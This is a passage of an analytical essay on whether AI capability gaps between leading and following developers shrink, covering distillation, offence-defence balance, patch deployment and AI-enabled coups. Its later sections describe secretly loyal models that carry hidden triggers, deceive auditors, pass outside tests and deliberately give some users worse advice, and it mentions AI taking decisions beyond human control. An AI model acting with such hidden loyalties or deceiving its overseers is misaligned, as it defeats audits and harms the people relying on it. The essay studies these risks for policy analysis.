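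Metrics without an upper limit are meek only if they grow extremely slowly. The exact condition is that *P*(*C*) divided by log log *C* tends to zero. The theorem also requires the slope of *P*, plotted against log log *C*, to eventually move in one direction only. The logarithm of compute is *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ for the leader and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀ for the follower, so the difference grows every year. If we take the logarithm again, the difference settles at log(log *b* / log *a*), which is 0.66 at the growth rates above. A metric therefore has to grow more slowly than log log *C* for the gap to close.

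Hardly any unbounded measure would meet that condition. Squaring compute, say from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, raises log log *C* by only 0.69. The logarithmic measure in the earlier example is mighty, which is why the lead there grew with the leader's spending. Fogelson and colleagues also cite evidence that an index combining many benchmarks rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which would make the index mighty even though every benchmark in it is meek.

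### How one trend can give both results

Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 693. The second model can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though its accuracy is less than one percentage point higher and further progress can only shrink that difference.

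Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data on task length. They assume that the leader's task length doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-4's release, and that the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. The next table applies their constants to two measures: the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the success rate on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. They describe such results as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

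| | Task length: leader / follower | Success on one-hour tasks: leader / follower | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 minutes / 6 minutes | 12% / 12% | 0 points |
| After 4 years | 11 hours / 1.3 hours | 89% / 56% | 33 points |
| After 8 years | 1,325 hours / 18 hours | 99.8% / 92% | 7 points |

The two models would become nearly interchangeable for a programmer who checks the AI's work every hour, but the leader's model would move much further ahead for one who wanted to hand over a whole project. The models also take longer to converge on longer tasks. For four-hour tasks, the gap in success rate peaks at 47 points after about five years.

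Chess shows the same thing in a contest. Researchers can rate players on a scale where each player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. Ignoring draws, suppose the world champion has a strength of 1, a follower's program 100 and a leader's program 10,000. The programs beat the champion 99% and 99.99% of the time, so a human opponent would hardly notice the difference. But when the programs play each other, the leader's wins 99% of the games. Developers with small budgets caught up long ago at beating people, and a program on a cheap smartphone can now beat any human player. The best programs may still get better at beating one another, at least until they approach perfect play.

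### Harm thresholds and rewards for being ahead

The ability to cause a particular kind of harm has an upper limit. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a better model can add little to that ability. Developers behind the leader will therefore eventually reach the threshold on fixed budgets, as long as shared progress continues. This part of the argument for convergence is consistent with the thesis that misuse depends on cost.

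However, Fogelson and colleagues note that some quantities relevant to misuse have no obvious upper limit, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it can exploit a weakness. An attacker's ability to adapt to active defenders also depends on how good those defenders are. A follower might be able to break into one hospital as reliably as the leader, but the leader could attack ten thousand.

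For power concentration, a shrinking gap may not matter if the whole reward goes to whichever developer is ahead, as in the winner-take-all markets described earlier. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards positional. Their framework doesn't cover them, because a positional reward depends on several developers' capabilities at once. The size of the gap would matter if chance helped decide who won. For example, if a government awarded contracts by test scores, and the scores varied randomly by far more than the gap between two developers, each would win about half the contracts.

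The leader's position can also weaken if customers won't pay for improvements. The leader can keep increasing its spending exponentially only if its revenue grows quickly enough to justify it. If customers don't value performance beyond some level, the leader may have to stop increasing its budget, and the gap in compute could then shrink too. For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue a particularly important measure of AI capability.

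Even if the gap eventually closes, the leader has an advantage until then. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", during which trusted organisations could study powerful systems before everyone has them. They acknowledge that it also lets small groups accumulate power. A group that took control of an army in a coup during the window would not lose that control when other people's AI improved.

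### Whether followers get the same efficiency gains

In these models, followers catch up because the effective compute a dollar buys is assumed to grow at the same rate for everyone. Experiments on older and newer training methods suggest that this assumption overstates small developers' gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the efficiency gains that an earlier study had estimated at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small AI model one at a time and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

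Most of the rest seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an earlier design called the LSTM. In the researchers' experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach modest performance and a 29th to reach higher performance. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, an early Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 352-fold. Better rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more data add another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. At very small budgets of about 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

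A 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms is therefore too high an estimate for small developers. Suppose the follower's algorithms improve only 1.67-fold a year, or half as many doublings. The gap in loss in the first table would then peak at 0.34 after 4.1 years, instead of 0.20 after 3.3. After ten years it would still be 0.21, more than twice the original figure. But it would keep shrinking. Fogelson and colleagues note that convergence on bounded metrics requires only that shared progress doesn't stop entirely.

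The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The experiments also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the result, that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If spending had stayed constant, they might have looked for methods that help small developers.

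The same appendix gives an extreme model of methods that depend on scale. Capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. If *A* rises from 10 to 100, the capability of a leader with *T* = 100 rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while that of a follower with *T* = 10 stays at 100. After that, even the leader gains nothing from better algorithms until it gets more compute. In this model, automating AI research could not extend a lead indefinitely without more chips.

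Secrecy is another reason that followers may benefit less. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a difficult exam came from compute, from progress shared by all developers, from its developer's own methods and from features of the individual model. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, while differences between developers were equivalent to multiplying it by up to 61.

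These private advantages matter most for models that use little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. The requirement would have fallen much more slowly for a follower without access to those methods. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance, and the best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. The study excludes reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of the compute used for several closed models, although leaving out the estimated models did not change its main findings. If the study is right, publishing every secret method would improve models that use little compute but would not let a developer with few chips catch up with the leader.

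Some methods spread even when their inventors don't publish them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders also copy followers, especially if the followers publish their weights, and using a copied method still requires a new training run. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

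### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Followers can use it to learn from the leader's model, but the leader has no better model from another company to learn from. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 technique in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Today the student usually learns from text alone. Its developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, keeps the good responses and trains the student to predict them token by token. Companies also routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

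A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student with 3 billion parameters initially solved less than 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder set, however, the student reached 11% with answers alone and only 12–16% with worked solutions.

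Smaller student models also lose more of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI compared versions of DeepSeek's R1 distilled into smaller models. R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Considering a wider range of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but does not close it. The reduction in compute can be much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill. That could matter for misuse, since a criminal group may not need a model that is good at everything.

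American companies and agencies think distillation has helped Chinese developers a great deal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, names three more companies and calls distillation the core of the Chinese developers' strategy.

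Others think this overstates the importance of distillation. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a student model a good start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese progress would continue without them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says distillation helps mainly in an early stage of fine-tuning, before extensive reinforcement learning on the developer's own systems. He expects it to matter less as the reinforcement learning stage grows, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that imitation also tends to break down over long tasks. If so, distillation would close the gap in short answers sooner than the gap in the length of tasks that models can complete.

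The number of exchanges Anthropic reports shows that competitors thought its outputs worth collecting, but it does not measure how much their models improved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a market in which a smaller company distils a larger one's model and charges less than the larger company because it spent less on data. Customers can benefit from the better models available, while the leader earns less from its investment.

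A follower can distil only models it can query. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for followers to keep up by distillation. Distillation therefore threatens a company that sells access to its best model much more than one that uses its best model in secret. A group planning a coup would have good reason to keep its strongest system off the market, and competitors would then have no outputs to train on unless somebody stole the system or leaked its outputs.

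## The view that misuse also depends on relative capability

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the target's defences, which AI can also improve. Attackers can do little damage with a cheap model that finds a certain kind of software flaw if the software's owners have already used a similar model to find and repair such flaws. In the earlier worked example, the follower never reached the dangerous level of capability if better defences raised that level as fast as the follower improved. If defences often keep pace in this way, misuse depends on how attackers' capability compares with that of their targets.

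A hospital's safety depends on what criminals can do and how well the hospital protects itself. This comparison between attacker and defender is different from the one that matters for a coup or a monopoly. Whether one AI company is two months or two years ahead of the next makes no direct difference to the hospital. But the longer it takes criminals to get models as capable as the best ones, the more time the hospital has to prepare.

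### What happens when both sides improve

Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Falling costs give both sides more capability for the same money, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides' investments grow. One of their models concerns software with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. On average, the attacker is left with

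*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws to exploit. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Exploitable flaws if the defender finds as many | Exploitable flaws if the defender finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker at first, because two sides that each find only a few flaws will rarely find the same ones. Later, better tools help the defender, who eventually finds nearly every flaw. Absolute capability therefore matters even in a contest. In the middle column, the two sides are equally good in every row, but the number of exploitable flaws rises from 9 to 25 and then falls to zero as both improve.

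Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army with few troops has to leave gaps in its line, as France did when it built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border. With enough troops, it can hold the whole front. The pattern requires that full coverage makes a point safe and that the defender can fully cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since interceptors sometimes miss and a very large number of them would interfere with one another. In that case, doubling both the attacker's missiles and the defender's interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the target, however many each side already has. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work.

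For software, they considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, both will find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the long run, the outcome depends largely on whether defenders can find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different contest model, in which attackers can also erode the protection that the defender's AI provides. The more the defender invests in AI, the more the attacker gains from further investment, so a defender's initial advantage can shrink as its spending grows.

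Both results concern defenders who invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that leading technology companies can be expected to do so, but many other organisations may not. If the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender doesn't look for any, the attacker can exploit all 50. So it may be a mistake to ask which side AI favours in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that question is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now.

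### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that defenders have a limited time to prepare, which is the adaptation buffer between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do later, but the buffer is useful only if people use it to put protections in place.

Toner recommends short delays, which postpone the end of the buffer, and better forecasting, which starts it earlier by letting defenders begin work before the capability has fully arrived. For example, AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025 Toner thought these tests were already clear enough for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, and that the buffer for it had begun.

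One objection to her approach is that only the frontier might matter, since defenders could always use the best model to protect themselves against weaker ones. GPT-6, for example, might repair any flaw that GPT-5 could find, or design a vaccine for any virus that GPT-5 could help create. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, but only as one part of a defence. She also suggests training the staff of power and water companies, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Most of these measures need little or no AI. A mask, for example, filters a virus regardless of which model helped to create the virus.

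Toner is not confident that this will be enough. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Operators of critical infrastructure might also be unable to change their security practices in time.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to sort such measures. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to influence the first two stages. Adaptation reduces the damage at the later stages without limiting the capability or its spread, much as a sea wall reduces the damage from climate change without reducing emissions.

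In one example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal uses AI to write convincing personalised emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details, which the researchers call avoidance. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise such emails and giving very few of them access to the designs. A remedy limits the damage after a theft, such as keeping some false designs on the company's servers so that the buyer cannot tell which ones work.

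Suppose avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed, and remedies halve the damage from each success. Expected harm then falls to an eighth of what it was, even though the criminals' AI is as capable as before. Only defence made the target harder to break into, so a threshold for "dangerous" capability covers only part of what determines the harm.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

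In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that society may not need to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading if it can adapt. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They see nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail everywhere at once, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

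AI also lacks a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Its main techniques are public, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Strict nonproliferation would therefore require governments to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it eventually abandoned. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

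Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But the precedent is weaker for organisations that never ran such tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that attackers had the advantage for a time when internet worms first appeared.

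Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the opposing case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper Toner was responding to. They agree that a technology should spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but they would restrict one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI fits this description in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument about infrastructure on what they call patch lag. Software such as the Chrome browser receives frequent updates, but a power plant may be unable to stop its machines to install one. The company that wrote its software may no longer exist, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Flaws can therefore go unfixed for years or even decades, and an attacker needs only one. To keep track of advanced chips, Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences, inspections and chips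 that disable themselves if they cross a border without authorisation.

Patch lag leaves infrastructure exposed, but that does not mean restrictions could protect it. If a plant will take ten years to replace its software, keeping capable models away from criminals for an extra six months changes little. Restrictions would have to last about as long as the repairs, which would be hard to achieve when open-weight models are only months behind the most capable ones. With or without restrictions, the plant has to replace its systems or isolate them from outside networks.

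Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their proposal has a political weakness. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and companies, and the US government has a poor record of providing these. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, since the president can do some of it alone. However, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, while diverting money and attention from the weak systems that make attacks dangerous.

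### Harms that a better defender may not be able to stop

Resilience works only if some affordable form of protection exists. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if none did. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

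Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. They could not have kept the method secret for long, because any capable science student would eventually have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal either. Having a far larger arsenal would not have made a country any safer from someone building such a bomb in a kitchen.

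The hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

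In such a world, misuse would depend on absolute capability, as the original thesis describes. The danger would begin when the method became easy enough and end only when protection became affordable. A more destructive method could be dangerous even if it were harder to use, because fewer people would have to attempt an attack. Bostrom thinks that to be generally able to survive such inventions, the world would need far stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance. Protecting everyone from misuse could then require a large concentration of power.

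People most often fear something like this in biology. According to Pilz and colleagues, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Hendrycks and colleagues add that treatments take a long time to develop, while a pathogen copies itself and spreads. Defenders with better AI would still have to test and manufacture a vaccine. And if biological AI approaches a performance ceiling, defenders will eventually have little or no lead.

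These arguments show that better AI may not be enough, but they do not rule out other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical laboratory skills, and governments can intervene at each step. It is unclear whether such controls could catch nearly every attempt. They would need to because, while a bank can survive many thefts, one release of a contagious pathogen might kill millions of people.

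Comparing the two sides' models can also be misleading. Fogelson and colleagues observe that offence and defence can require different abilities. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at writing patches or detecting intruders, so a higher general score for the defender's model does not guarantee that the defender will win.

### Why protection has to be deployed

A lead in AI capability protects people only if defenders deploy the defences it produces. An AI system might find a flaw and write a patch within an hour, but a hospital remains exposed until someone tests and installs the patch. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) describes this as the new bottleneck. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. On average, attackers first used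 a flaw less than a day after it was disclosed. The rise in repair time has several possible causes, including a larger number of flaws to fix, but better tools for finding flaws had not made repairs faster.

Defenders have advantages that attackers lack, such as legitimate access to their own systems and far more staff. Aspen Digital stresses that none of these advantages automatically protects them. During Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, some maintainers of free software asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not fix them quickly enough.

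Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what a developer achieves by withholding an open-weight release, and separates three times that are easy to confuse:

- The release lag is how long after a closed model an open-weight model with similar performance appears.
- The substitution time is how long a particular attacker needs to get an adequate model by any route.
- The deployment time is how long defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection.

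The substitution time can be shorter than the release lag, because an attacker might steal a closed model or buy access through an intermediary. It can also be longer, because a small group may not have the hardware to run a released model. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

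Suppose a frontier model can find a new kind of flaw in hospital software, and the software's suppliers get access to it immediately. Six months later, an open-weight model can do the same. If patching takes three months, the hospitals are patched three months before the open-weight model appears. If it takes twelve, they are exposed for six months after it appears. The table also shows what happens if attackers get an equivalent model earlier or later than six months.

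| When attackers get an equivalent model | Patching takes 3 months | Patching takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 months, by theft | Exposed for 1 month | Exposed for 10 months |
| After 6 months, when the open-weight model appears | Safe 3 months ahead | Exposed for 6 months |
| After 9 months, once they can afford the chips | Safe 6 months ahead | Exposed for 3 months |

This race repeats with every new frontier model. If patching always takes twelve months and attackers are always six months behind the frontier, hospitals never catch up, because they are protected against what the best models could do a year ago, while attackers can do what the best models could do six months ago.

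In reality nobody knows these times in advance. Commey treats them as random and calculates the chance that selected defenders finish deploying before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone:

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Here *τ* is the length of the defenders' exclusive access in years, *μ* is one divided by their average deployment time, and *λ* is one divided by the attackers' average substitution time. If attackers need a year on average and the exclusive access lasts six months, the chance is 73% when patching takes three months on average and 32% when it takes twelve. Withholding the model forever would raise the 32% only to 50%, so cutting the patching time to three months would help these defenders more than any extension of their exclusive access.

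Withholding a model can even favour attackers. Commey assumes as a baseline that sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and that ordinary defenders need 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders. A public release would give the model to everyone in both groups who still lacked a substitute, including a larger share of the defenders. But it would also give the model to opportunistic attackers, who may have had no other way to get anything similar, and nobody could take it back.

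Whether to release the model therefore depends on how much harm those attackers would do and how much protection the extra defenders would deploy. Commey compared four policies, ranging from permanently controlled access to publication with minimal restrictions, and found that each was best under some assumptions. Commey's inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the substitution or deployment times. Open-weight models are estimated to be four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, but this describes only the release lag.

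Misuse therefore depends on an absolute threshold of capability only where defence does not keep up, either because no affordable protection exists or because people do not install it in time. A hospital that never updates its software becomes vulnerable once a criminal group can afford a good enough model, no matter how much better defenders' models are.

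## The view that power can concentrate without a lead

A president who already commands an army may not need better AI than anyone else to carry out a coup. AI that can do a soldier's job and obeys the president could be enough, even if the courts and the opposition have equally capable systems. This view conflicts with the thesis, which holds that a coup requires a lead because opponents with equally good AI could resist. Forethought, whose argument about exclusive access supports the thesis, also describes two routes to a coup that need no lead over rival developers. AI workers and soldiers are openly loyal to a single leader in one route and secretly loyal in the other.

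### AI loyal to one leader

Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought argues that this need for cooperation spreads power through society, and that AI good enough to replace these people would remove that need.

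In one of the paper's scenarios, rising tension between two powers leads an army to hurriedly buy robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders, including ones that help the head of state seize power.

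Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, discusses a similar case in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A US president could argue that military drones have never checked whether an order was lawful, so new ones shouldn't either. The president's advantage would come from deciding how the robots behave. The president would not need brilliant strategic advice from an AI to see the benefit of having all the robots on one's side. A judge with an equally good model could get legal advice from it, but could not install it on robots that the government controls.

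Something similar could happen in the civil service without robots. Officials can delay, refuse or report an order they think is illegitimate. AI systems trained to put the president's instructions first would do none of these things. Forethought considers this especially worrying in bodies meant to check the president, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let a government exercise powers it currently lacks the staff to use. For example, it could investigate its opponents, and only them, for every minor tax error.

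Stead and Hobbs distinguish unequal access to AI from unequal advantage gained from it. A government and its citizens might all use the same model, but only the government can combine it with a police force and prisons. If loyal AI also replaced the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might otherwise remove a ruler, the result would be what Stead and Hobbs call "unitary leadership".

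The remedies concern who controls the AI, and would be needed even if everyone had equally capable systems. Forethought recommends that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that people should be able to shut the weapons down with a switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. It also wants AI systems to follow the law, but somebody has to interpret the law in disputed cases. If the systems accepted a committee's interpretation, the committee could use them to take power. If they interpreted the text themselves, somebody might exploit a loophole. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test the systems on an enormous range of unusual cases before relying on them.

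### Hidden loyalties

A company executive has no authority to make an army's robots obey the company, so the loyalty would have to be secret. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests and this hasn't been disclosed. In a simple version, a specific phrase triggers one planned action, while in a more flexible version the model looks for opportunities and chooses how to help.

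An executive could introduce such a loyalty long before the army bought anything. If AI systems did most of a company's research, the executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one generation designed or operated military equipment. In the interview, Davidson suggests that a coup might succeed with only 10% of military systems secretly loyal, provided the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

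Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are technically possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train simple ones into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only give the model inputs and read its outputs fail to detect them. The paper also mentions a widely used frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but this is a weaker example because it does not show that anyone intended the behaviour. Neither case comes close to a model that could help take over an army.

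Competition between developers does not remove this danger. Forethought considers the risk of a coup serious even when several companies have similar capabilities. If an army buys all its systems from one company, that company could corrupt them no matter how good its competitors' models are. Those models help only if someone uses them to inspect the army's systems or replace some of them.

Davidson thinks the technical obstacles are much greater for a company than for a head of state, who can demand loyalty openly. A company would have to hide the loyalty, and somebody might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model, or find suspicious examples in the training data. A general-purpose model also probably wouldn't control every drone directly, so it would have to plant weaknesses in hundreds of specialised systems while military contractors checked the designs.

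The executive would also have to worry that a model able to deceive auditors might be deceiving the executive too. Davidson doubts this would deter the executive much, because the company could train the model to pass outsiders' tests, then check its loyalty to the company with more sophisticated tests that the model had never practised on.

A secret loyalty can also create a hidden lead. Forethought notes that a secretly loyal model could help its master fully while deliberately giving everyone else worse work or misleading advice. An opposition party might then believe it had the same AI as the government because both had bought the same product.

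### Why falling costs could increase this risk

AI can replace human cooperation only once it can do work such as guarding a building or processing a benefits claim without the people who do it now. This threshold is absolute, like the one for talking a novice through a laboratory procedure.

The threshold also depends on which people the ruler still needs. A ruler with a robot army but human mechanics depends on the mechanics, who could refuse to repair the robots. The AI also has to be reliable enough for the ruler to trust it. 80,000 Hours points out that people seeking power may hesitate to use AI if they fear it will turn on them.

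Once such systems exist, a government can use them without being at the frontier, either by buying them or by downloading a model and paying only to run it. Robots may become cheaper too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that mass production could reduce this to under $1. At $18 an hour, running 10,000 robots around the clock for a year would cost about $1.6 billion. At $1, it would cost about $88 million, which even some poor governments could afford. These figures only illustrate the effect of price, because current robots cannot do everything a soldier does.

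Falling costs can therefore increase the risk of power concentration as well as misuse. In the earlier example, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget reached the leader's original capability after 3.4 years. If that capability had been enough to replace soldiers, a government using the follower's model could have replaced its army at that point, even though the leader was still just as far ahead.

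Davidson thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic are at particular risk, because their leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power. AI companies could refuse to sell to these governments, but Davidson expects this only to delay the problem, since China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to them.

However, a government with outdated AI would be secure only against weaker opponents. Unarmed protesters could not overcome its robots, but a foreign state with much better AI might be able to hack them. If the ruler's domestic opponents also had autonomous weapons, the outcome would depend partly on whose were better. The claim that power can concentrate without a lead is most convincing when the ruler already controls the army and the police.

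### States that no longer need their citizens

Power could also shift without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern states serve their citizens partly because they rely on them for labour, taxes and military service. Governments had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The paper argues that this dependence may do more than elections to make governments respond to the public.

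AI could weaken this dependence without any sudden jump in capability. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If companies replace workers with AI, more of this income will go to the AI's owners, and governments will collect more of their taxes from those owners. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such governments to those of countries that rely on oil or minerals. Ordinary people in these countries are often worse off than people in countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

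Suppose a government collects $120 billion a year, including $96 billion from taxes on workers' wages and spending. A month-long general strike could cost it up to $8 billion. If highly automated companies later pay $108 billion of that total and keep running during the strike, it could cost the government at most $1 billion. Workers would have the same legal right to strike but much less bargaining power. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that uprisings would have little force against an automated army.

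People might get little warning of this change from their wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. People could therefore become richer for years while the work that gave them influence was disappearing.

The argument is about an incentive, and laws and institutions can resist incentives. Norway, for example, has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. 80,000 Hours notes that voters, civil society and the media would try hard to keep their power, and that AI could also make governments more transparent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while many essential jobs still required people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

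Gradual disempowerment concentrates power only if a few people continue to direct the AI, for instance because they own the companies or run the government. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems make so many decisions, so quickly, that no human controls the outcome.

### A lead over whom?

Equal capability between developers can hide large differences in access to AI. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable systems, but each at first gives its newest one only to a few executives. Most employees get it three months later, outside auditors after six months and the public after nine. If the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete doubles every three months, company A's executives have the following leads.

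| Compared with | Lag behind A's executives | Ratio of task lengths | What the lead could help A's executives do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's executives | None | 1 | Nothing |
| Most of A's employees | 3 months | 2 | Hide a project from their own staff |
| Outside auditors | 6 months | 4 | Conceal a secret loyalty |
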